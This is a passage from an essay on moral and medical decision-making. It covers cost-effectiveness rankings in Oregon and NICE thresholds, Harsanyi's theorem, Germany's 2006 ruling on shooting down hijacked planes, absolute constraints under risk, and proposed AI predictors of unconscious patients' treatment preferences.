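The American physician David Eddy replied to Hadorn that the fault lay in Oregon's data and its pairing of conditions with treatments, not in cost-effectiveness analysis itself. There is good evidence for part of this. In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 means they are unrelated, the correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commissioners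 had rearranged by hand. The list that was supposed to follow cost-effectiveness therefore matched the published estimates less closely than the one that relied on judgement.

Even in the final version, the pairs were also very broad, and about half gave the treatment only as "medical therapy" or "medical and surgical therapy". The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that, because the pairs were so broad, some patients with excellent prospects would go without treatment while others with much worse prospects received it.

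Better data would not answer every objection, because people could still refuse the trade in the example of the eighty caps even if all the figures were correct. But refusing such trades can mean that more people die. In another 1996 study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined American spending on measures that save lives, from medical screening to pollution controls, and estimated that spending the same money more consistently could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year. Even if the true figure is much lower, many people are dying because of choices that nobody would defend on reflection. Redirecting the money would trade some lives for a larger number of others, so someone who gives absolute priority to rescue has no obvious reason to oppose it, unless they think that lives may not be weighed at all.

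### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave what is still the strongest formal argument for adding up benefits. He made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function can represent them.
2. The moral ranking of those prospects, from the point of view of society as a whole, obeys the same axioms.
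3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are morally equal. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is morally better.

It follows that the moral ranking maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities,

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

in which every weight is positive.

By the assumption about indifference, the moral value of a prospect depends only on how much utility it gives each person. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, each person's utility from the toss is halfway between their utilities from the two prospects, and the moral value of the toss must also be halfway between the moral values of the two prospects. The same reasoning applies to any other odds. Moral value must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.

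Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example about fairness. Suppose Maria and Sam are equally ill, there is one dose of a drug, and giving it to either would be equally good. Harsanyi's second assumption implies that tossing a coin is just as good, since its value lies halfway between two equal values. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Sam a fair chance, so he denied that the moral ranking obeys the axioms. Harsanyi's defenders reply that Sam suffers a further harm if the doctor just picks Maria, and that his utility should reflect it. This reply preserves the theorem, but it requires unfairness to be bad for Sam himself, even if he never finds out.

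Some egalitarians reject the third assumption instead. Suppose a gamble will give either Maria or Sam a utility of 10 and the other 0, with equal chances, while a safe policy gives each 4.9. Both prefer the gamble because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But one of them is certain to end up with 0, and an egalitarian may think this makes the safe policy better. This is a serious challenge, though accepting it means overruling a preference that Maria and Sam share.

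Amartya Sen questioned what the sum in Harsanyi's theorem measures, since the utilities represent preferences and the theorem does not show that they measure how well off people are. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, so the hospital team could not have used it to decide how much the daughter's wishes should count against her father's. QALYs settle this by counting a year of perfect health equally for everyone, which is an attractive convention but a separate moral decision. The theorem supports adding up QALYs only if they match people's utilities, and they don't for someone who would give up years of life to see a grandchild born.

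### Comparing without a common unit

The expected utility axioms also require that, of any two prospects, one ranks above the other or they rank exactly equal. Critics often deny this by saying that dignity or relief from pain is "incommensurable" with extra years of life. In the strict sense, two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Joseph Raz instead used the word to mean that neither value is better and they are not equally good either, which Ruth Chang prefers to call incomparability.

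Values can be compared even if they have no common unit. Nobody has a unit for both a comfortable death and the birth of a wanted child, but a successful fertility treatment is clearly worth more than one extra minute of pain relief. So a health service may still be able to rank dignity against other things, even though dignity has no price. Oregon's commissioners ranked comfort care above infertility treatment without converting either into the other. Sociologists would call such a conversion commensuration.

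Some pairs of treatments are harder to rank. Suppose neither a month of good hospice care nor a course of fertility treatment seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, slightly nicer hospice food would make the hospice care the better option, but most people would still be undecided. Raz concluded that in such cases neither option is better and they are not equal, so it is reasonable to choose either. Chang thinks they can still be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, a strict ranking of 709 items will put some adjacent treatments in an arbitrary order, and that order determines which one patients can get if the money runs out between them.

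### NICE's threshold

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates each new medicine separately instead of keeping a master list. It calculates how much more the medicine costs than existing treatment for each extra QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), the old standard required a medicine to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered other factors, such as how uncertain the evidence was.

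The urge to rescue people has influenced these rules. In 2009, after disputes like the one over Herceptin, NICE relaxed the threshold for drugs that extend life near its end. In 2022 it replaced this with severity weights, which depend on how much healthy life patients lose compared with other people of their age. If patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85 per cent of what they could have expected, NICE multiplies the drug's benefit by 1.2. If they lose at least 18 QALYs, or 95 per cent, it multiplies the benefit by 1.7. With the higher weight, a drug that costs an extra £50,000 for one QALY counts as costing about £29,400 per QALY. The weights change how much a benefit counts, but it can still be traded against others. In the Oregon example, a weight of 1.7 would make the operation worth 136 dental caps instead of eighty.

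NICE makes other adjustments too. It says it can pay about 10 per cent more on average for treatments that can cure, and can take account of serious health inequalities, as it did with a gene therapy for sickle cell disease. It also says it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases.

The government confirmed in December 2025 that the standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000, and the change took effect in April 2026. The health minister Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*, told Parliament that it was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. NICE accepted that the elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service, which is reasonable but doesn't show that £35,000 is the right figure. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, and it expected the change to add three to five medicines or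 new uses a year. If the health budget doesn't grow to match, the money has to come from other patients' care. Karl Claxton and other economists estimated in 2015 that the health service produced an extra QALY for about £13,000, so spending £30,000 to gain one QALY could mean that other patients lose more than two.

The threshold still leaves a decision to the committee. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt point out in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds* that a committee may choose an acceptable figure anywhere within the range. If a drug costs £31,000 per QALY, a committee that settles on £35,000 will recommend it, but one that settles on £25,000 will turn it down at that price. NICE publishes the committee's reasons, so a patient who is refused the drug can at least read and dispute them.

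## The German ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft

In 2005 the German parliament authorised the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if nothing else would stop hijackers from using it to kill people on the ground. This would mean killing the passengers, whereas a NICE committee that turns down a drug leaves patients without treatment but doesn't kill them. A year later the Federal Constitutional Court declared this part of the law void because saving other people's lives could not justify killing the passengers.

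### What the law allowed

Germany passed the law in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a smaller domestic incident. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre. The man turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed and did not resist arrest.

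Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act made shooting down a plane a last resort. Air force pilots first had to observe the plane and try to warn and redirect it, and could then force it to land or fire warning shots. If that failed, only the defence minister or a deputising minister could order them to shoot it down. The minister could do so only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use the plane to kill people and that nothing else would prevent it.

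Four lawyers, a patent attorney and an airline captain challenged the provision, arguing that they often flew and might one day be on such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* found for them on two separate grounds.

One ground concerned federal powers. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the federal government send soldiers to help the states deal with disasters and grave accidents. The Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, explains that the soldiers are there to support police work, so they may not use types of weapon that the police don't have. If a disaster affects several states, the whole cabinet must also approve the deployment, but the Act would usually have left this to one minister because there would be so little time. This ground was enough to make the provision void even for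 a plane carrying only hijackers. In 2012 the Court relaxed the limit on weapons and allowed military ones in exceptional catastrophes.

The other ground was human dignity, and the 2012 decision did not change it. Parliament cannot avoid that ground by amending the constitution, because the Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity from amendment.

### The argument from dignity

Parliament may limit the Basic Law's right to life by statute, but any such statute must respect Article 1, which makes human dignity inviolable. The Court took this to mean that every human being has an intrinsic worth, whatever their health, achievements or status, and that the state may not treat anyone as a mere object.

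The passengers on a hijacked plane are trapped and cannot influence what the hijackers or the air force will do. They are also victims of a crime, and the state owes them protection. If the state shoots the plane down, it kills them to save others and decides alone whether they live. The Court concluded that the state would then treat them as objects, as the hijackers already do.

Supporters of the law replied that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. If a plane has 164 people on board and each loses ten minutes, they lose about 27 hours in total, which is very little when measured in quality-adjusted life years. The Court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left. It also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. They might overpower the hijackers, as some passengers may have tried to do on the fourth plane in 2001.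 An association of airline pilots told the Court that fighter pilots can't get close enough to see much, that the hijackers' aims would usually be uncertain until the end, and that ministers might therefore give the order too early.

The Court also rejected the argument that, by boarding, passengers consent to being shot down, which it called a preposterous fiction. It rejected the argument that the passengers become part of the weapon because this denies that they are human beings. It left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to save the state itself, since the Act dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the state's existence. The state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution permits.

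The Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers, because they have chosen the attack and can stop it at any time by turning away. Holding them responsible for that choice treats them as people who make choices. The ruling did not cover war, and it did not decide whether someone who shot down a plane with passengers on board anyway would be guilty of a crime.

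### Price and dignity

The phrase "mere object" entered German constitutional law through the jurist Günter Dürig, who drew on Immanuel Kant in the 1950s. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes things that have a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent. A bus has a price, because a company that loses one can buy another. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can act on moral principles, and that we must never treat them merely as means.

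Saying that the state would be killing the passengers as a means is odd, though, because their deaths do nothing for the people on the ground. Shooting would work just as well if only the hijackers were aboard, whereas a surgeon who kills a patient for her organs needs the patient. Many philosophers who condemn the surgeon would call the passengers' deaths a side effect, which enough good might justify. The Court's stronger objection is that the state would be disposing of the lives of innocent people whom it has a duty to protect. That objection applies whether or not the passengers are useful, but it may forbid too much, since it seems to rule out diverting a flood from a city towards a farmer who cannot get away.

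The Court treats dignity as a constraint on what the state may do to each person. If dignity were instead a very great value, and the state had to preserve as much of it as possible, the dignity of the people on the ground would count in favour of shooting down the aircraft.

### The vote on "Terror"

*Terror*, a courtroom play by the lawyer and writer Ferdinand von Schirach, first performed in 2015, presents a case like this. A terrorist hijacks a Lufthansa plane and forces the pilots to head for a full football stadium in Munich. Lars Koch, an air force pilot, shoots the plane down against orders, and the audience votes on whether he is guilty. German television showed a film version on 17 October 2016. According to The Irish Times' *Germans grapple with TV movie moral dilemma*, seven million people watched Koch stand trial for murdering 164 people to save 70,000 spectators. DW reports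 that 86.9 per cent of those in Germany who voted, by phone or online, acquitted him.

These viewers chose to vote, so they may not represent the public. More seriously, they were judging a man rather than a law. German criminal law separates the question of whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is to blame, and a defendant in a terrible dilemma may have an excuse for a wrongful act. Someone could therefore agree with the Constitutional Court on every point and still acquit Koch. Thomas Fischer, then a senior federal judge, criticised the broadcast for ignoring the distinction between wrongfulness and blame.

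Suppose, however, that all 86.9 per cent meant that he was right to shoot. A voter who wants to know whether he was right has to think about the passengers and the spectators, because there is no result to consult until she and the others have voted. If everyone had only tried to guess the winning side, we could learn nothing about the shooting from the result. An accepted outcome of this kind can't replace people's judgements, because it depends on judgements they have already made for other reasons.

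A defender of the majority can accept this and say that the vote is still good evidence. The ruling was also just an opinion, held by only eight judges. The viewers had heard speeches for both sides, unlike Delphi's crowdworkers, who mostly judged one-line descriptions. Any viewer might also one day be on such a plane or in such a stadium, so they weren't like slave owners voting on slavery. Suppose that you have an equal chance of being any of the 70,164 people involved, and that they all die if Koch holds fire. If he shoots, your chance of dying falls to 164 in 70,164, or about 0.23 per cent. Everyone in that position would have a reason to want him to shoot, so the argument doesn't depend on the fiction that passengers consent when they board.

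This is a powerful argument, but it justifies shooting in more cases than most of its supporters would want. If nobody knows whether the hijackers will attack, and everyone survives if they don't, the expected number of deaths from holding fire is 70,164 multiplied by the probability of an attack. Shooting kills 164, so the argument favours it whenever that probability is above 0.23 per cent. If the probability were 1 per cent, the air force would destroy 99 planes that would have landed safely for each one that would have hit a stadium. Someone who acquitted Koch could easily object to that, because the attack in the play is practically certain and a real minister would have to decide without that certainty.

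### Taurek and Parfit on counting lives

Much of the case for Koch depends on the numbers, but the philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) he imagined six people who will die without a drug. One, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance.

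Taurek argued that each of the six would lose one life, their own, and that nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. If he were saving objects from a fire, he would add up their value, but he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose. He also argued that if the drug belonged to David, David would be allowed to keep it. He thought a stranger would then be allowed to give it to David, which would be hard to explain if everyone had a duty to save the five.

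Derek Parfit replied in "Innumerate Ethics" (1978) that David may favour himself because his own life is at stake, but a stranger doesn't have this excuse. He also denied that one person has to experience the total suffering for it to matter. There is more suffering if five people are in pain than if one is, even though nobody feels all of it. He argued that counting treats people equally, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more. Parfit's position seems stronger. Suppose one person needs the whole drug and another needs only half, and then a third arrives who could be saved with the other half. On Taurek's view, the third person's arrival makes no difference to what anyone should do.

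The 'hijacked plane' case doesn't depend on whether Taurek or Parfit was right. They were discussing whom to help, and someone who agrees with Parfit can still think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Taurek's argument also does little to support sparing the passengers. Nobody can save them, so there is no point in tossing a coin, and each spectator stands to lose decades of life while each passenger loses minutes. The spectators therefore have the stronger claim even if we compare people one at a time, without adding up their losses. So the objection to shooting down the plane has to come from a limit on killing.

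### Building the limit into a ranking

An optimiser chooses whichever option ranks highest. Some philosophers argue that it can still respect a limit of this kind, because the ranking can include the limit. This approach is known as consequentialising. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe: take whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory and treat them as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents an absolute ban by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own violations. The German state could similarly rank every outcome in which it has killed innocent people below every outcome in which it hasn't.

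Brown shows that this doesn't work for every moral theory. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds on which the right options in any choice are those that rank highest. If every choice has a finite number of options, this claim is equivalent to three conditions.

- **Agent neutrality.** The same options are right whoever is choosing. Suppose that either you or I will kill an innocent person. A constraint against killing tells you to prefer the outcome in which I do it, and tells me to prefer the one in which you do. No single ranking can agree with both. If the ranking simply counts killings, whoever commits them, it favours killing one person to stop someone else from killing two, which is what the constraint forbids.
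- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right. An absolutist who thinks that every available act violates someone's rights may say that all of them are wrong, but some option must come top of a ranking.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, then *y* is never right in a choice that includes *x*. Consider a theory that permits anything with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best option. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the same option becomes right, although the one worth 100 is still available and still right.

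The usual way to avoid agent neutrality is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Brown objects that this leaves no single good that everyone should maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees and defends a version of consequentialism in which value is the same for everyone but constraints still apply to each agent. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, argues that such constraints make more sense within consequentialism than outside it.

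This dispute matters for defining consequentialism but much less for designing an optimiser. The air force needs only its own ranking, and it can rank the killings it commits last. It would then make the choices the Court demands, at least when the facts are known. Somebody still has to decide that those killings belong there, just as somebody has to decide which options are forbidden in the hospital example.

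### When a strict priority has no score

Suppose the state ranks its options first by how many innocent people it kills, and considers how many it saves only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first is the same. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) point out in *Axiological absolutism and risk* that many moral theorists accept a similar priority, and would always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches.

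If there are finitely many options, the state can easily turn this ranking into scores by giving the worst option 1, the next worst 2, and so on. If deaths come in whole numbers, there is also a formula that covers every case. If the state kills *k* innocent people and saves *s*, let

score = *s* / (1 + *s*) − *k*.

The fraction is always less than 1, so saving more people can never make up for killing one. Holding fire at the stadium scores 0 and shooting scores about −163.

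No such formula exists if the quantity with priority can take any value on a continuous scale, as the probability of killing an innocent person can. Suppose every option did have a score. For each probability, take two options with that risk, one that saves nobody and one that saves one person. The option that saves someone must score higher, and there is always a fraction made of two whole numbers between the two scores. The gaps for different probabilities never overlap, since any option with a lower risk must outscore any option with a higher one, so each probability would need its own fraction. But all the fractions can be put in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are not enough fractions and the scores cannot exist. The economist Gérard Debreu made this point about lexical orderings in 1954.

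A computer can still follow a strict priority. It can store the risk and the benefit as two numbers, and compare benefits only when the risks are equal. Or it can round each risk to, say, six decimal places, which leaves finitely many values and makes a single score possible again. But the rounding then has moral consequences, because it determines which risks are treated as equal, and the people on the ground affect the decision only when the risks are equal.

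### Constraints under risk

Probabilities cause a deeper problem for absolute constraints. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, what should you do when there is some chance he is innocent?

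The Court's exception for hijackers raises the same question. Suppose a plane seems to carry only hijackers, but there is a 4 per cent chance that it also carries an innocent passenger. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules that an absolutist might adopt. Under the first, the ban applies whenever there is any chance of killing an innocent person. The air force could never shoot, and by the same standard a court could never punish anyone, since there is always some chance that a defendant is innocent. Under the second, the ban applies only when an innocent person is certain to die. It would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

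The remaining rule sets a threshold for the risk of killing an innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and two such planes are approaching different cities. Shooting down either plane carries a 4 per cent risk, so the air force may do it, whatever it does about the other. But shooting down both carries a risk of 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, which is over the threshold. The rule therefore absolutely forbids firing both shots, even though it permits each by itself.

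An absolutist can reply that the two shots belong to one series, and that the first uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer answers that adding up risks this way would soon shut down the criminal courts. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001 per cent, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. The 1,006th conviction would still take the total risk of convicting an innocent person over the threshold. If each jury counted only its own earlier verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on which jury a defendant got.

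Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. This would still allow courts to punish people, since each innocent person's risk of punishment is small, but Huemer gives a counterexample. A soldier can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Either act will save many more lives than it takes. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk.

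Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* offers a more technical response, describing two decision rules that avoid the inconsistency. One ranks acts by their expected rightness and uses expected good only to break ties. This rule is extremely strict, because even a slight difference in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any number of lives. If holding fire carries no risk of wrongful killing, the air force must hold fire.

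The other rule limits how much a benefit can count against a wrong. It is meant to solve a problem that Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk, and then nothing is absolutely forbidden. A limit prevents this. For example, let saving *s* people count for 0.05 × *s* / (1 + *s*), and let killing one innocent person count for −1. A 4 per cent risk of killing one person then counts for −0.04. Saving 70,000 people counts for almost 0.05, so the air force may shoot, but saving three counts for only 0.0375, so it may not. If the risk is 6 per cent, the air force may not shoot, however many people it would save.

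Now suppose each of the two planes is heading for a stadium of 70,000. Shooting down one is worth about 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. Shooting down both is worth about 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, because saving the first stadium already brings the good close to its limit. The rule is consistent, but it requires the air force to protect one stadium and let the other plane hit its target. Lee-Stronach accepts that defenders of a limit have to explain why helping one person should matter less because others also benefit. His explanation is that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. That would explain why happiness obtained by torturing a child counts for little, but not why the second crowd matters less than the first.

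Huemer's own solution is to replace the absolute ban with a large but finite weight for each wrong. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 1,000 people. A 4 per cent chance of killing one then counts as 40 lives, so the air force may shoot down either plane, or both, if each threatens a full stadium. It may not shoot down Koch's plane, because the 164 passengers count as 164,000 lives and there are only 70,000 people in the stadium. This rule handles risk better than the others, but it would let the state kill the passengers if the stadium held more than 164,000 people. It therefore sets an exchange rate between the passengers and the people on the ground, which in Kant's terms gives the passengers a price.

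## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient what she wants, but in many countries they are supposed to find out what she would have said. Under the standard of substituted judgement, whoever decides for the patient should choose what she would have chosen, out of respect for her autonomy (her authority over her own life). The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which they should choose whatever would be best for her.

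An advance directive, in which someone writes down her wishes while she is well, can settle what she would choose if she became unconscious. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that most people never write one, and that existing directives often fail to cover the decision that comes up. They describe S, a married woman of 26 with no directive, who was still in a vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want the feeding tube.

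A forecast is much more appropriate here than it was for Delphi. "What would S have chosen?" is a descriptive question, and the standard already includes the moral judgement that her choice should govern. Unlike Nadia with the notebooks, S's husband isn't forecasting his own decision, so he can't be accused of predicting when he should be deliberating. If a computer can answer the question better than he can, it seems perverse not to use it.

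### How often relatives guess right

Researchers test relatives by asking a patient who can still decide whether she would want a ventilator or resuscitation in an imaginary scenario, such as a coma after a stroke. They separately ask her surrogate, the person who would decide for her, to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

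The finding about discussion is less certain than the 68 per cent figure. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, but it includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

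Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, but that depends on what "chance" means. A coin toss would be right half the time. If 75 per cent of patients refuse a treatment, though, always guessing "refuse" will be right 75 per cent of the time, with no knowledge of the individual patient. We can't tell from an average over 151 scenarios how much the relatives' knowledge added in each. We also can't expect surrogates to be right 100 per cent of the time, since patients may give a different answer next week, as the kidney respondents did.

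### From survey answers to a "digital psychological twin"

David Wendler, who co-wrote the 2006 review, and the bioethicist Annette Rid set out a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and preferences in various medical scenarios. A statistical model would then estimate how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. Doctors could enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

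Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on text by or about the patient. This might include her emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Engineers could give the medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training. Doctors could then ask the resulting "digital psychological twin" questions, including how certain the patient would be and how much she would want her family involved.

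### The tests so far

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor from the survey answers of 1,811 older Swiss adults. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data of the kind found in medical records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest. The best result was 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. None of the three is a fine-tuned language model of the kind Earp and colleagues have in mind.

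In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues got almost the same figure from GPT-4. They used real answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 artificial patients, who each chose between two treatments 48 times. The treatments differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five to 64 per cent with ten and then levelled off.

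Supporters of the P4 often cite a higher figure, 85 per cent, from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had language models answer survey questions as those people would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest that accuracy of this sort would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would have matched only 68 per cent of the original answers, which is the relatives' score. Other simulations have done worse. In a consumer-choice experiment reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models that stood in for particular people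 predicted their choices less than 60 per cent of the time.

None of these tests used a real decision about an unconscious patient. This is partly unavoidable, because if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether they were right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a researcher named Ahmad who is developing models with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He eventually aims for the models to be right about two-thirds of the time, which would match the accuracy of relatives.

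It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Suppose a man always refused injections because he was terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues say a P4 should identify the treatment that fits his deeper values, even if he would have chosen something else, so they would not want it to refuse injections for him. This is sensible, but it makes the question less descriptive than it first seemed, because someone has to decide which of his wishes came from fear and which from his values. It also means that the existing tests measure the wrong thing, or at least something slightly different, since they score a model on the answer that people actually gave.

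### Eighty per cent and a daughter who disagrees

Helen is 74 and had a severe stroke yesterday. She can't breathe without a ventilator and has no advance directive. A predictor gives an 80 per cent probability that she would refuse ventilation, but her daughter Clare says Helen would want it.

The 80 per cent is useful only if the model is well calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 patients who receive this figure would refuse. A model can be right 70 per cent of the time overall without having this property. Suppose that it does, and that Clare is as accurate as the surrogates in the 2006 review. Suppose also that she is equally likely to be wrong in either direction and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. If Helen would refuse, there is a 32 per cent chance that Clare would say what she has said, and if Helen would accept, the chance is 68 per cent. The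 probability that Helen would refuse is therefore

(0.80 × 0.32) / (0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 0.68) = 0.65.

Clare's disagreement should reduce the doctors' confidence from 80 to 65 per cent. If she were right 80 per cent of the time, there would be an even chance that Helen would want the ventilator, and if she were right 90 per cent of the time, Helen probably would. So the doctors need to know why Clare disagrees. She may be unable to face losing her mother. Or she may remember that Helen's brother spent three weeks on a ventilator last winter and that Helen said she'd have wanted the same chance, in which case the average accuracy of surrogates is a poor guide to Clare's. The doctors also need to know whether Clare's opinion went into the model, since one version of the P4 would use relatives' answers as training data. If it did, they would be counting her opinion twice.

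The calculation gives a rough estimate of how likely Helen is to have refused, but it doesn't settle what to do. Ventilating her against her wishes would be a serious wrong, but the doctors could stop in a week, whereas they couldn't undo her death. That makes a short trial of ventilation attractive, but the model's prediction may not apply to a short trial. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a 2007 article that Wendler co-wrote, quotes a typical research scenario in which the patient has already been in a coma on a machine for a few months. Someone could easily refuse treatment in that scenario and still want a week of ventilation to see how things go.

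Helen's doctors might also be working under a different standard. English law, for example, requires doctors to decide in the patient's best interests, and the patient's past wishes are only one of the things they must consider. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using predictors for these decisions too. Somebody would then have to weigh the prediction alongside the other considerations.

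### Is matching her preference enough?

The Italian bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that respecting someone's autonomy is not the same as giving them the "right" treatment. This is clearly true of patients who are awake. If a surgeon correctly predicts that a conscious patient would agree to an operation and performs it without asking, the patient gets the treatment she would have chosen but still has a serious complaint.

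Helen can't make quite the same complaint, because nobody could have asked her. Earp and colleagues describe the aim as respecting patients because they were once autonomous, and this doesn't require a prediction to count as Helen's own decision. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, accepts that other benefits could justify a predictor, such as honouring the patient's unique identity or reducing the burden on her family. His objection therefore changes the case for predictors more than it undermines it, but it does rule out using one to avoid a slow and difficult conversation with a patient who can still take part.

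In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) went further, arguing that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her reasons, which only another autonomous agent can fully do. They also thought someone should test preference prediction, and both went on to work on the Swiss predictor. Earp and colleagues replied that if a grandfather wouldn't want to be treated in a coma when his chance of full recovery was less than 25 per cent, knowing this helps even if nobody knows why.

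That reply works when the patient's situation is the one the prediction was about. Otherwise, the reasons behind the predicted choice matter. Suppose Helen would refuse a ventilator because she thinks that people who go on one never come off. If her doctors expect her to breathe on her own within a fortnight, her reason doesn't apply, and it's hard to see how following the predicted refusal would respect her. If she would refuse because she can't bear the thought of being unable to speak, her reason might still apply.

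### Statistics about other people

A different objection concerns the evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator at random for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1 per cent probability that he got in without paying. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but hardly anyone thinks he should lose. In 2018, Nathaniel Sharadin compared the original patient preference predictor to this kind of "naked" statistical evidence. Stephen John raised a related objection. In its strong form, it is that people deciding for a patient may use only reasons and evidence that she would have taken into account herself.

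One explanation of the rodeo case is that the evidence against the man would be the same if he had paid. Similarly, a model that knows only Helen's age, sex and religion would give 80 per cent even if she were among the 20 per cent who want ventilation. An email in which she discusses ventilators is different, because she would probably have written something else if she had wanted something else.

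But a court that lacks good evidence can dismiss the claim, whereas a hospital has to ventilate Helen or let her die. If the doctors ignore the statistics and ventilate her because most people want to live, they are relying on a cruder statistic. The objection gives them good reason to look for evidence about Helen herself and prefer it if they find it, but it doesn't show that they should disregard the 80 per cent figure when they have nothing better.

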